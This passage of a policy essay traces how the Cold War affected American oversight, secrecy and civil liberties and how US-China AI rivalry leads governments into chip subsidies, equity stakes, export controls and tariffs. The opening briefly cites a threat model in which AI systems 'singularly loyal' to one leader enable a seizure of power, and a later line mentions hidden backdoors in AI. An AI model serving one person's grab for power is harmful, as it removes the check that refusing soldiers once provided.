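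But citizens still have another check after the end of the draft, because soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed within days. Replacing even a small professional army with machines that obey whoever holds the right credentials would remove this check. Fearon cites work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on the danger that a head of state, a general or the head of an AI project could create an AI workforce "singularly loyal" to one person. Such a person would need the cooperation of far fewer people than any earlier ruler who seized power by force.

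Small secret projects are also hard for legislators to supervise. The Roosevelt administration hid the Manhattan Project's money in the military budget, and only a few leaders in Congress knew what it was for. Harry Truman, who led a Senate investigation of waste in war spending, dropped an inquiry into the project's plants when the secretary of war asked him to. He received a full briefing only after he became president.

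## The Cold War as a test

The American government kept much of the Manhattan Project's secrecy after 1945 because the Soviet Union soon became its rival. The two superpowers prepared for a war with each other for more than four decades, until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, but the war never came. Theirs is the longest modern arms race, and historians have read enough of the American files to see what happened to free speech, privacy and the checks on government during it.

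Many other changes in those decades had little to do with the Soviet Union, and changes that would have happened without a rival do not count as effects of the race.

### Lasswell's prediction

Before the United States entered the Second World War, *The Garrison State* (Lasswell, 1941) described a society in which "specialists on violence" replace businessmen as the most powerful group. Military rule had existed before, but no society had permanently combined it with modern industry.

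His mechanism starts with aircraft that can kill civilians far behind the front. Everyone then shares the danger, and a government that expects war begins to judge wages, schools and factories by what they add to fighting strength. Modern factories are easy to sabotage, so the rulers need willing workers. They use propaganda, a universal duty to work, somewhat more equal incomes, and forced labour for people they distrust. Plebiscites replace elections. The rulers also hold down civilian consumption and use war scares to make people accept it. Scares that never lead to fighting eventually stop working, so the rulers come to want some bloodshed.

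Lasswell expected unskilled workers to suffer most, because machines were making them less valuable in factories and armies. He called the whole picture probable but "not inevitable", and he hoped it would prompt research on how to preserve democratic values.

It was mostly wrong as a forecast for the United States. Elections, rival parties and an independent Congress survived, and consumers bought more than ever. But he was right that fear would increase government spending. In March 1948 General Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, warned in a telegram that war could come with "dramatic suddenness". Word of it got out, and Congress soon approved about $3 billion in extra defence money. Two years later NSC-68, a secret government strategy paper, discussed military spending of up to a fifth of national output. Congress was unlikely to agree until North Korea invaded the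 South that June. But the invasion was real, not staged by American officials to keep the public obedient.

Both sides of the American debate over foreign intervention used the fear of a garrison state. The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* recounts that opponents said joining foreign wars would militarise the country, while supporters said letting Germany conquer Europe would do so.

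### Friedberg's answer

*In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (Friedberg, 2000) examines why the United States did not become the garrison state Lasswell described. European rulers had built strong tax offices and bureaucracies to support their armies. The United States, protected by oceans, had avoided most of that process. When the Soviet threat arose, the country had a constitution that divided power and a public that distrusted central government. Many of the highest officials shared that distrust and restrained themselves.

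Friedberg looks at how Washington raised money and soldiers and directed arms production, military research and the industries that supported them. In each case, a more intrusive plan had serious support but lost. Truman, for instance, repeatedly asked for universal military training, but Congress never put it into effect. In "Fortress America", his review of the book for the Washington Examiner, Victor Davis Hanson adds that local resistance defeated plans to scatter factories away from likely targets, and that the share of eligible young men drafted fell from 6 per cent in 1953 to under 0.5 per cent by 1960.

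The restraint had limits. The draft took more than 380,000 men in 1966, and the top rate of income tax stayed above 90 per cent from 1951 to 1963. Hanson also expects critics to ask how private an arms company is when it depends on government contracts.

The spending figures broadly support Friedberg. These shares of gross domestic product (GDP) come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*:

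| Fiscal year | US defence spending, % of GDP | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 3.6 | Before the Korean War |
| 1953 | 14.2 | Korean War peak |
| 1957 | 10.1 | Eisenhower's second term begins |
| 1979 | 4.7 | After Vietnam |
| 1986 | 6.2 | Peak of the Reagan build-up |
| 1991 | 4.6 | The Soviet Union breaks up |

Spending averaged about 7.5 per cent of output from 1948 to 1989, on a slightly different measure that counts purchases of goods and services. Hanson describes spending in the 1950s and 1960s as modest and below 10 per cent of output apart from occasional spikes, but it was at least 10 per cent every year from 1952 to 1957. Even at its peak, spending was well below the fifth of output mentioned in NSC-68.

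Nobody knows the Soviet share precisely. In 1989 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* gave the Soviet defence minister's figure of 3 per cent, which it called a transparent fiction, and Mikhail Gorbachev's of 9 per cent. American intelligence agencies estimated 15 to 17 per cent, and a private group, the Committee on the Present Danger, estimated 23 to 25 per cent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, the agencies thought the share had risen since the early 1970s, when it was 12 to 14 per cent.

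The agencies may also have misjudged the size of the Soviet economy. According to the historian Trachtenberg, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan complained that economists had thought it was about three times its actual size. If Moynihan was right, and the agencies were right about what the Soviet military cost, the military's true share of the economy would have been 45 per cent or more. Hardly anyone has claimed a share that high, so at least one of those estimates was probably far off.

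### Whether restraint helped to win

Friedberg thinks that American restraint kept the economy inventive and the public willing to go on competing. The Soviet Union's heavier military burden seems to support him, but much of the difference may come from the smaller size of the Soviet economy. A declassified CIA paper put the dollar cost of Soviet military programmes in 1983 at $235 billion, against $204 billion for the American ones. It put the burden at about 14 per cent of Soviet output and 7 per cent of American output. Because the programmes cost similar amounts and the Soviet economy was much smaller, the Soviet burden would have been heavier even if both governments had been equally intrusive.

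Besides crediting restraint, Friedberg says in the same book that the relentless American search for better weapons put pressure on the Soviet Union, and that arms-control efforts may have been counterproductive. He defends a combination, a hard technological race run by a state that leaves most of society alone. The Claremont Review of Books objects that if pressure worked, more of it in the 1940s and 1950s might have ended the Cold War sooner, in which case restraint prolonged it. Nobody can rule that out, because there is only one Cold War to study.

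The political scientist Stephen Krasner suggested a simpler explanation for the restraint: nuclear weapons gave the United States formidable military power without a strong central state. Friedberg replies that the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too and responded very differently. That comparison is weak evidence, because Stalin had built a command economy long before he had a bomb. Britain, a nuclear-armed democracy with a more active state, is a better comparison. It decided in 1957 to rely more on nuclear weapons and end conscription, and it called up its last conscripts in 1960, thirteen years before the United States ended the draft. At least for conscription, nuclear weapons may explain more of the restraint than American distrust of government does.

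### What Americans lost

In March 1947 Truman ordered loyalty checks on all federal employees. Historians estimate that by 1956 agencies had dismissed about 2,700 people and another 12,000 had resigned. Eisenhower's 1953 order made "sexual perversion" grounds for dismissal, and agencies forced out thousands of gay men and lesbians.

Soviet spies had worked inside the American government, so the rivalry was a real reason for some checks. But party politics probably did as much to make the federal loyalty programme so broad. Truman set up the commission that designed it three weeks after the Republicans won Congress in 1946, and the country had gone through a similar red scare in 1919 without an arms race.

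The United States also lost some of its strength because of this suspicion. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his security clearance in 1950 and spent five years under restrictions before leaving for China, where he led the country's missile programme.

The reversal was slow, and it came too late for most of the people who had lost careers. In 1956 the Supreme Court limited summary dismissals to sensitive jobs, in 1975 the Civil Service Commission dropped its general ban on gay employees, and in 2017 President Obama revoked what remained of Eisenhower's order.

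Atomic secrecy has lasted longer. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen working alone. Rivalry is a good explanation for that rule. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada helped make the bill stricter, although the habit of secrecy came from the war against Germany. The Act also strengthened one kind of oversight by giving the bomb to a civilian commission instead of the army and creating a powerful committee of Congress to watch the commission. A few legislators therefore learned more than they had during the war, but voters still learned very little. The basic rule is still law, although Congress let private companies into civilian nuclear power in 1954 and Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed 204 secret nuclear tests in 1993.

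Officials used this secrecy to hide abuses. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, almost all without their informed consent. An advisory committee that President Clinton appointed in 1994 identified some 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments conducted between 1944 and 1974, though most used small doses that were unlikely to cause harm. The committee also found a 1947 memorandum in which an official ordered secrecy for human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits.

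The case that rivalry caused the experiments is fairly weak. The injections began before the Cold War, and the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated for forty years, had no military purpose. There is a much stronger case that rivalry helped to conceal the experiments. Congress passed a law on research with human subjects in 1974, after journalists exposed Tuskegee, and Clinton apologised for the radiation experiments in 1995.

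The largest losses of privacy became public in 1975 and 1976, when a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies. The CIA had opened more than 200,000 letters over twenty years, and the National Security Agency had obtained copies of millions of telegrams. In 1956 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had begun a covert programme to disrupt the Communist Party. The FBI later used the same methods against civil-rights groups, opponents of the Vietnam War and the Ku Klux Klan, and in 1964 it sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself.

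The Cold War explains the FBI's pursuit of communists better than it explains the bureau's later targets. Once the FBI had money, secret methods and no one checking its choices, domestic politics and the prejudices of its director, J. Edgar Hoover, decided much of what it did.

The exposure began outside official oversight in 1971, when burglars broke into an FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent its files to newspapers. Hoover shut the programme down within weeks. Congress then created permanent intelligence committees and in 1978 required warrants from a special court for spying on foreign agents inside the country. It did so while the Soviet Union was close to the height of its military power, so a state can restore safeguards in the middle of a race. Many of the new limits gave way after the attacks of September 2001, when the enemy was a terrorist group with no hope of matching American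 power.

### What Americans gained

Rivalry also embarrassed the government into keeping some of its promises. In *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), the legal historian Mary Dudziak used diplomatic files to show how closely officials followed foreign reports of lynchings and segregation. In 1952, in the case that became *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination was helping communist propaganda. When the Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, the government's Voice of America radio service quickly broadcast the news around the world.

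Dudziak's evidence is strong for what moved presidents and diplomats, who wrote their reasons down, but weaker for the courts and Congress. The *Brown* opinion does not mention foreign affairs, civil-rights lawyers had been winning cases against segregation since the 1930s, and black voters who had moved to northern cities were becoming too important for politicians to ignore. The Cold War also hurt the movement. The State Department took away the singer Paul Robeson's passport in 1950, partly because he criticised American racism abroad. Dudziak herself thinks the rivalry favoured formal equality, which looked good overseas, over deeper economic change.

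The main civil rights laws remained in force after the Soviet Union collapsed, which is some evidence that they no longer depended on competition with it. In 2013, however, the Supreme Court disabled an important part of the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

The link between rivalry and public science is easier to show. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Within a year Congress had created a civilian space agency and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and for teaching in science, mathematics and languages. Federal spending on general science, space and technology rose from $141 million in fiscal 1958 to $6.7 billion in 1966, according to the U.S. Government Printing Office. Some of this might have happened without Sputnik, since sponsors of the education law had wanted federal aid for years, but they had been unable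 to pass it.

This gain partly faded once the Americans were winning the race to the Moon. By 1975 the same budget line had fallen to $4 billion, before adjusting for inflation, but the student loans lasted. Congress at first required borrowers to swear that they did not support groups seeking to overthrow the government, but dropped this requirement in 1962 after several universities refused to take part.

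### Higgs's ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that government grows in emergencies and shrinks afterwards, but not to its old size. Agencies and their clients defend what they have gained, courts have approved new powers, and the public has grown used to them. Government is therefore already larger when the next emergency begins. The Independent Institute, where he was a senior fellow, says he made the same argument about the response to the September 2001 attacks.

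Defence spending fits the ratchet pattern for about a generation. It rose from 5.0 per cent of GDP in 1950 to 14.2 per cent in 1953, and by 1956 it had fallen only about halfway back, to 10.0 per cent. But by the late 1970s it was below the 1950 level, and in 1997 it was 3.3 per cent, less than in 1948. The fit is better if the starting point is 1940, when the figure was 1.7 per cent.

Total federal spending did keep growing, from 15.6 per cent of GDP in 1950 to 21.8 per cent in 1990. Most of that growth was in pensions, health and other social programmes, which rose from 5.2 to 10.8 per cent, according to U.S. Government Printing Office figures. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built a much larger government than the United States did, so big government does not need a military emergency. When the military's share of output rose, private spending fell by about the same amount,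 so the arms race did not simply come at the expense of civilian programmes. The historian Michael Hogan's *A Cross of Iron*, which the Claremont Review of Books contrasts with Friedberg's account, might suggest that it did. Hogan could still be right that Washington would have built more houses and schools without the Cold War.

Legal powers fit the theory better than budgets do. In 1973 a Senate committee found that four old states of emergency were still in force, one of them from 1933, and that some 470 laws gave presidents special powers during an emergency. Congress passed a law in 1976 that ended those powers two years later, but presidents have since declared dozens of new emergencies. The draft shows why the theory is hard to judge. Draft registration returned in 1980, but the government has conscripted nobody since. A power that remains in law but goes unused is a smaller loss than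 one in regular use, though a later government can revive it faster than it could pass a new law.

### What happened to Soviet institutions

The Soviet Union had little oversight before the Cold War, because Stalin had already crushed his opponents and taken control of industry. The race mainly reinforced this system. Military factories got the best materials and engineers, and the government left whole cities off public maps. Officials even kept secrets from each other. During arms talks around 1970, a Soviet general reportedly asked the Americans not to describe Soviet weapons in front of his civilian colleagues.

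The arms race protected intellectual freedom in one field, physics. In 1948 Stalin let the agronomist Trofim Lysenko suppress genetics, which had no obvious military use at the time. The following year, ideologues were preparing a similar attack on modern physics. By one account, the authorities called it off after Igor Kurchatov, the head of the bomb project, warned that the bomb could not be built without relativity and quantum mechanics.

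Friedberg also sees reason to believe that the Soviet military accepted Gorbachev's reforms in the 1980s because it feared falling further behind in technology. If so, the rivalry that had pushed the Soviet Union towards militarisation later helped to open it up, though the failing economy alone gave Gorbachev enough reason to reform.

### Where AI differs from the Cold War

The federal government paid for about two thirds of American research and development in the mid-1960s, and it owned the country's nuclear bomb material. Private companies now lead in AI and spend mostly their own and their investors' money, so a government that wants to control the technology has to bargain with them or coerce them. Friedberg's evidence that Americans resist a strong state does not show that they would also resist a strong company. The Church Committee could demand files from agencies because Congress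 funded them. It lacked that leverage over private laboratories, although it could summon their executives.

The American and Chinese economies are also intertwined. American trade with the Soviet Union seldom exceeded a few billion dollars a year, while goods trade with China was more than $580 billion in 2024. Each side can therefore do the other serious harm without a war, and each has more to lose from a complete break. Chinese-born researchers do much of the best AI work in American laboratories, so a new round of loyalty checks could drive away many people like Qian.

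Finally, AI is a general-purpose technology, while the nuclear and space races, as CNAS points out, had comparatively specific goals. Few people needed plutonium for their jobs, so Congress could restrict it with little effect on daily life. A similar law for AI would affect hospitals, banks and schools. AI's breadth also makes surveillance cheaper. The CIA needed people to open the letters it read, which limited how many it could read.

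## Why competition for growth draws the state into markets

The American government has found ways to influence the AI industry, even though Congress cannot cut an AI company's budget as it could cut the CIA's. Since 2022 it has paid companies to build chip factories, acquired about a tenth of Intel, and let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. China's government has intervened for longer and in more ways.

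Even a government without a rival has some reasons to intervene in markets. Suppose a chip factory would cost $10 billion and bring its owner only $8 billion, so no company will build it. If other American firms would gain $3 billion from having it nearby, a subsidy of a little over $2 billion would persuade a company to build it and leave the country $1 billion better off.

Rivalry gives governments more reasons to intervene. If other firms would gain only $1 billion, the factory would make the country poorer, but a government might still pay for it as insurance against an embargo. The US government might also forbid a sale that would earn an American company $1 billion and add $3 billion to China's output, because China would gain more, even though the sale would make both countries richer.

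### What makes an asset strategic

Governments call many industries strategic without saying what they mean. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, reserve the term for goods and technologies whose importance to national rivalry markets do not price, so that companies and armed services left to themselves will handle them badly. They express this as a product:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

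An externality is a gain or loss that falls on people outside a transaction. "Nationalization" (used here in a different sense from state ownership) is the degree to which that gain or loss falls on one country and not on its rivals. Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns, for example, are important but not strategic, because most countries can easily make or buy them. Basic medical research has large external benefits, but rivals share them.

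The externality can arise in several ways:

- **Cumulative advantage.** Experience and scale keep newcomers out, so private investors may find entry too expensive or too risky. China's makers of aircraft engines still lagged behind the leaders despite government support.
- **Shared infrastructure.** Railways enriched farms and factories all over the United States, and the companies that laid the track collected only part of the benefit.
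- **Dependency.** A few suppliers control something that buyers cannot replace. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives, and a British blockade cut Germany off.

When a rival depends on a state for inputs, that state also has a reason to withhold them. Japan relied on the United States for 80 per cent of its oil when Washington imposed an embargo in 1941.

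Advanced chips meet all of these criteria. Few companies can afford to make them, better chips improve computers, robots and machine tools, and a small group of factories supplies both armies and civilian industry. But the policies based on these criteria can conflict. American companies had about half the world market for chip-making equipment when Ding and Dafoe wrote. Refusing to sell this equipment to China exploits China's dependency, but it also reduces American companies' revenue and may shift sales to Japanese and European competitors, who can spend the money on research.

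The case for treating AI laboratories the same way is weaker, at least financially, because investors have so far left no funding shortfall for the government to cover, though they may yet pull back. An opinion article, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about thirteen times what Congress set aside for chip factories in 2022. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help pay for chips, then withdrew the idea, and David Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

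### What the United States got wrong about Japan

American officials tried to identify strategic industries in the 1980s, when Japan was overtaking American manufacturers. Ding and Dafoe found that the officials often chose badly. A 1986 Commerce Department report warned of a trade deficit in "high-tech" industries, but its figures included scales and cash registers. When analysts counted high-tech products rather than industries, a deficit of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988 became a surplus of $3.5 billion.

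In 1986 Washington also persuaded Japan and other countries to limit their exports of machine tools. Japan dominated only some types, such as grinders for ceramics. For other types, new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain were already reducing dependence on Japan, and the agreement hindered these suppliers.

Meanwhile, officials overlooked a real chokepoint. In November 1988 Avtex, a clothing company, announced that it was closing. It was the only producer of a rayon fibre the United States needed for missiles and rockets, and the remaining stock would have run out before a replacement could be found. The government and the aerospace industry had to negotiate a deal to keep it open.

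Ding and Dafoe do not claim that better choices would have changed the outcome, since Japan's economic troubles later weakened its machine-tool industry. They also warn that a government can correctly identify a strategic asset and still do more harm than good through cost overruns, favours to lobbyists and subsidies that displace private investment.

### Intervention without safety rules

People often describe a government as either regulating AI or leaving it alone, but it can do four separate things:

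- A **subsidy** uses grants, loans, tax credits, cheap power or guaranteed prices to make an investment more profitable.
- **Ownership** gives the state shares, which may or may not come with votes or a seat on the board.
- **Control over sales** decides who may buy a product, and on what terms.
- **Safety regulation** requires a company to test for dangers, report them or fix them.

A government can do the first three and neglect the last. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. By the end of that year, his administration had bought shares in several companies and claimed part of Nvidia's revenue from China. Such measures limit a company's freedom over its business but don't necessarily make its products safer.

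But rivalry can also support inspection. Ding and Dafoe describe a "poisoned-chalice" risk, in which an adversary tampers with parts or data before they reach the buyer. A government worried about hidden backdoors in its AI will want someone to look for them, even if it has no interest in protecting consumers.

### Subsidies and stakes in the United States

These are the main American measures of 2022 to 2025 that put public money into chips, minerals and power:

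| Measure | Date | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS and Science Act | August 2022 | $39 billion for factories, about $13 billion for research and training, and a 25% tax credit that Congress raised to 35% in 2025 |
| MP Materials, a rare-earth miner | July 2025 | $400 million for preferred shares, which with warrants came to about 15% of the company, and a guaranteed minimum price for ten years |
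| Intel | August 2025 | $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the shares |
| Three Mile Island nuclear plant | November 2025 | A $1 billion loan to restart a reactor that will supply power under a contract with Microsoft |

The MP Materials deal fits Ding and Dafoe's test well. China makes about 90 percent of the world's rare-earth magnets, which go into car motors and missiles, and its export restrictions in the spring of 2025 halted some car production lines abroad. MP runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States. The Pentagon guaranteed MP $110 a kilogram for its main product, nearly twice the market price at the time, so that Chinese producers could not drive the company out of business by cutting prices.

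Intel is a less clear case. It is the only American company that makes advanced processors at home, but it was also losing money and customers. The government paid for its shares with $5.7 billion in awarded but unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also gave up its right to reclaim or share in the profits from $2.2 billion in earlier grants, so the public gained shares but lost some of the conditions attached to the money. The deal does discourage Intel from giving up majority control of its factories, because the government could then buy another 5 per cent of the company cheaply.

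The US government has supported data centres mostly with land and permits. A July 2025 order directed agencies to speed up environmental reviews for projects that need more than 100 megawatts, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centres and power plants. Private companies still pay for nearly all the buildings and chips.

### The price of selling chips to China

American policy on chips has moved back and forth between denying them to China and profiting from them:

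- In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.
- In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with those limits. As Becher notes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, it reversed itself three months later.
- In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD said they would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales in China.
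- In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent.
- In January 2026 he put a 25 per cent tariff on the H200 and similar chips.

The revenue share had a doubtful legal basis. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging a fee for an export licence. The tariff avoids both problems, at least formally, because it falls on imports. According to HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*, chips bound for China must first travel from Taiwan to the United States for testing by an independent laboratory, and the government collects the tariff when they arrive.

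Trump imposed the chip tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs for national security, according to *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips* (Buchwald and Eadicicco, 2026). He said in his proclamation that the United States makes only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs. But the tariff exempts chips for American data centres and other domestic uses, so it gives American buyers no reason to switch to American-made chips. In effect, it is a charge on chip sales to China, though the White House has said that broader tariffs may follow.

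In December 2026 lawmakers questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, behind closed doors. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee and a political opponent of the president, said afterwards that Teter had warned the company that there was no lawful way to simply hand over profits, and that the administration then devised the tariff as a workaround. The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale* quotes his account.

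Charging for the sales also gives the Treasury a financial interest in them. It collects $2.5 billion on $10 billion worth of H200s, and nothing if officials decide the chips are too dangerous to sell. Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker* attributes a strategic argument for selling to executives such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who say exports keep foreign customers dependent on American technology and pay for research. If they are right, a 25 per cent charge makes little sense, because it gives Chinese customers another reason to switch to Chinese chips.

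In November 2026, the government also tightened control over remote access to American chips. Chinese companies had been renting the chips in data centres abroad, where rules on shipments to China did not apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close this gap. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The bureau is part of the Commerce Department, but according to the notice, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

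Under the US rule described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, a small fraction of a large AI data centre. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Officials think middlemen in those countries may send chips on to China.

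American control therefore now extends to what a Malaysian data centre may rent to a Chinese company. But the same rule also reduced control by abolishing most of a worldwide licensing system that the government had introduced in January 2025 but never enforced, including its controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

### Chip funds and computing vouchers in China

China's national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, started in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. The government and state-owned investors added a second fund of 204 billion yuan in 2019 and a third of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion, in 2024. The funds buy shares in chip companies, so subsidies in China usually come with a state ownership stake.

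Local governments also subsidise computing. In 2025 Shanghai promised 600 million yuan in vouchers that companies could spend on rented computing power. According to press reports, several provinces cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips.

That discount is part of a wider effort to replace American chips. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over supposed security flaws in the H20, and officials reportedly told data centres with state funding to use Chinese chips. Jacobs's *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips* reports that Chinese customs delayed or refused some shipments after Washington approved the H200. *Trump strikes 25% tariff on Nvidia’s H200 AI chips bound for China* (ARY News, 2026) reports that Beijing was also drafting limits on purchases of foreign chips. Both governments have thus obstructed sales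 of American chips to China, giving Chinese chip makers protected customers.

China can also influence American companies that need its approval for a merger. *Moolenaar* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, gives the committee chairman's account of Teter's testimony. By that account, Nvidia secretly promised Chinese authorities not to move critical technology to the United States, as a condition of buying the networking company Mellanox.

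### The platform crackdown

From 2020 to 2022 the Chinese government cracked down on some of the country's most successful private companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped what would have been the largest share offering in history, by the payments company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. In 2021 they fined the online retailer Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power, and removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it listed in New York. They also banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects. Investors in Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion.

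Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who argues that officials used the campaign to push large platforms towards core technologies such as AI and driverless cars. That would make it part of the competition with the United States. But much of the campaign had domestic aims. Ant's lending worried financial regulators, and the tutoring ban was meant to make raising children cheaper. The campaign also included ordinary antitrust and data-protection law of a kind Europe also has.

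China's regulatory campaign against its internet platforms eased when growth weakened. In April 2022, during the Shanghai lockdown and a property slump, the Communist Party's leaders promised to support the platform economy. In January 2023, a senior central bank official said the campaign was basically complete. In February 2025, Xi Jinping met Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and other executives and encouraged them to invest.

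The Chinese government kept some of the control it had gained. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it the right to appoint one of three directors. The US government's 9.9 per cent stake in Intel gave it no right to appoint a director, so the size of a stake is a poor measure of state control.

### Whether freer markets grow faster

The easing supports an argument against the idea that competition for growth draws the state into markets. If state direction wastes money, a country that wants to outgrow its rival should do less of it. American AI companies raised most of their money from private investors, and DeepSeek, which startled them in early 2025, grew out of a Chinese hedge fund.

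There is plenty of evidence of waste in China. A chip company in Wuhan that had planned to invest 128 billion yuan collapsed in 2021 without having sold a chip. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip conglomerate, defaulted on its bonds in 2020, and in 2022 investigators detained the head of the Big Fund and several colleagues on suspicion of corruption. Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren studied Chinese companies from 2007 to 2018 and found that direct subsidies tended to go to less productive firms, whose productivity did not then improve. In an introduction to Di's essay, the analyst Rebecca Arcesati describes China's economy as designed to tolerate inefficiency and falling profits.

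But industrial policy has also built industries. In the 1970s South Korea promoted steel, shipbuilding, chemicals and other heavy industries after a partial withdrawal of American troops left it more exposed to North Korea. The economist Nathan Lane found that the targeted industries expanded, their customers benefited, and the gains lasted after the policy ended in 1979. The Big Fund also invested in SMIC, which made the advanced processor in a Huawei phone in 2023 despite American export controls.

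The effects of subsidies seem to depend a great deal on their design. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that Chinese subsidies raised productivity growth more when they went to competitive industries or encouraged competition. Panle Jia Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Zahur found that support for shipbuilding greatly increased China's share of the world market but earned low returns, and that subsidies for new shipyards were especially wasteful.

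The shipbuilding result looks like a poor investment if the goal was economic returns, but it might count as a success if the goal was naval capacity. A study for the International Monetary Fund put the cost of China's industrial policy at around 4 per cent of output a year, and estimated that it lowered productivity by about 1.2 per cent by misallocating resources. If that loss is a one-time drop that does not slow later growth, China does not fall further behind each year, so it may be able to keep such policies for a very long time despite competition.

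American intervention also risks favouritism. The New Republic reports that Huang told lawmakers Nvidia had given $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom before it got permission to sell the H200 to China. The timing does not prove that the gift bought the decision. But when a president negotiates with one company over one product, outsiders can hardly tell a strategic judgment from a favour. A published rule that applies to every company is easier to check.

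### Rivalry or domestic politics

A government measure is a result of rivalry only if the government would not have taken it without a rival. That is clearly true of export controls and partly true of the CHIPS Act. Congress passed the act after a pandemic chip shortage had shut car factories, and members wanted jobs in their states, but they also barred recipients of the subsidies from expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years. China's Big Fund predates the American controls, but Chinese leaders were already worried about relying on foreign chips when it was set up in 2014.

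The restrictions on Japanese machine tools are useful evidence because lobbying explains them poorly. The American industry was made up of many small firms that would have struggled to organise, and its workers could easily find other jobs. Ding and Dafoe conclude that national security was the main motive. Japan was an American ally, so economic rivalry can produce this kind of intervention even when neither side expects a war.

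Government stakes in AI laboratories have much more to do with domestic politics than with competition with China. Trump and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders agree on very little, but both argue for public stakes on grounds that do not depend on that competition. In June 2026 Trump said that Washington might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, arguing that the public should profit from the industry's success, as Hale (2026) writes in *'It would make 'em rich'*. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that Sanders would go further.

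The US government has bought stakes in companies before for reasons other than rivalry with another country. In 2009 it took about 60 per cent of General Motors to save it from collapse, and it sold its last shares in 2013 at a loss. The charge on H200 sales is even harder to attribute to rivalry, since a government that thought the chips would decide the race would presumably not allow their sale at any price.

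Even so, rivalry makes such measures easier to carry out. Section 232 lets a president impose tariffs without a new vote in Congress if he gives a national-security reason, and the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon used for MP Materials, gives him similar freedom to support industries. A president who wants revenue or jobs therefore has a legal incentive to cite China. Higgs's ratchet may apply, because the powers remain available for other purposes.

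### From contracts to nationalised laboratories

Governments already influence AI companies by buying from them. A contract is the mildest form of control, because a company can refuse it and is still subject to courts, state laws and the press. But the US president can use the Defense Production Act to require companies to put government orders first, and a lab short of chips might have to delay its other work.

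Export licensing gives officials more power over companies and makes it harder for outsiders to see how that power is used. The Export Control Reform Act keeps licence applications confidential and exempts most decisions from the usual court review. Congress can still investigate, and in November 2026 senior Democrats opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

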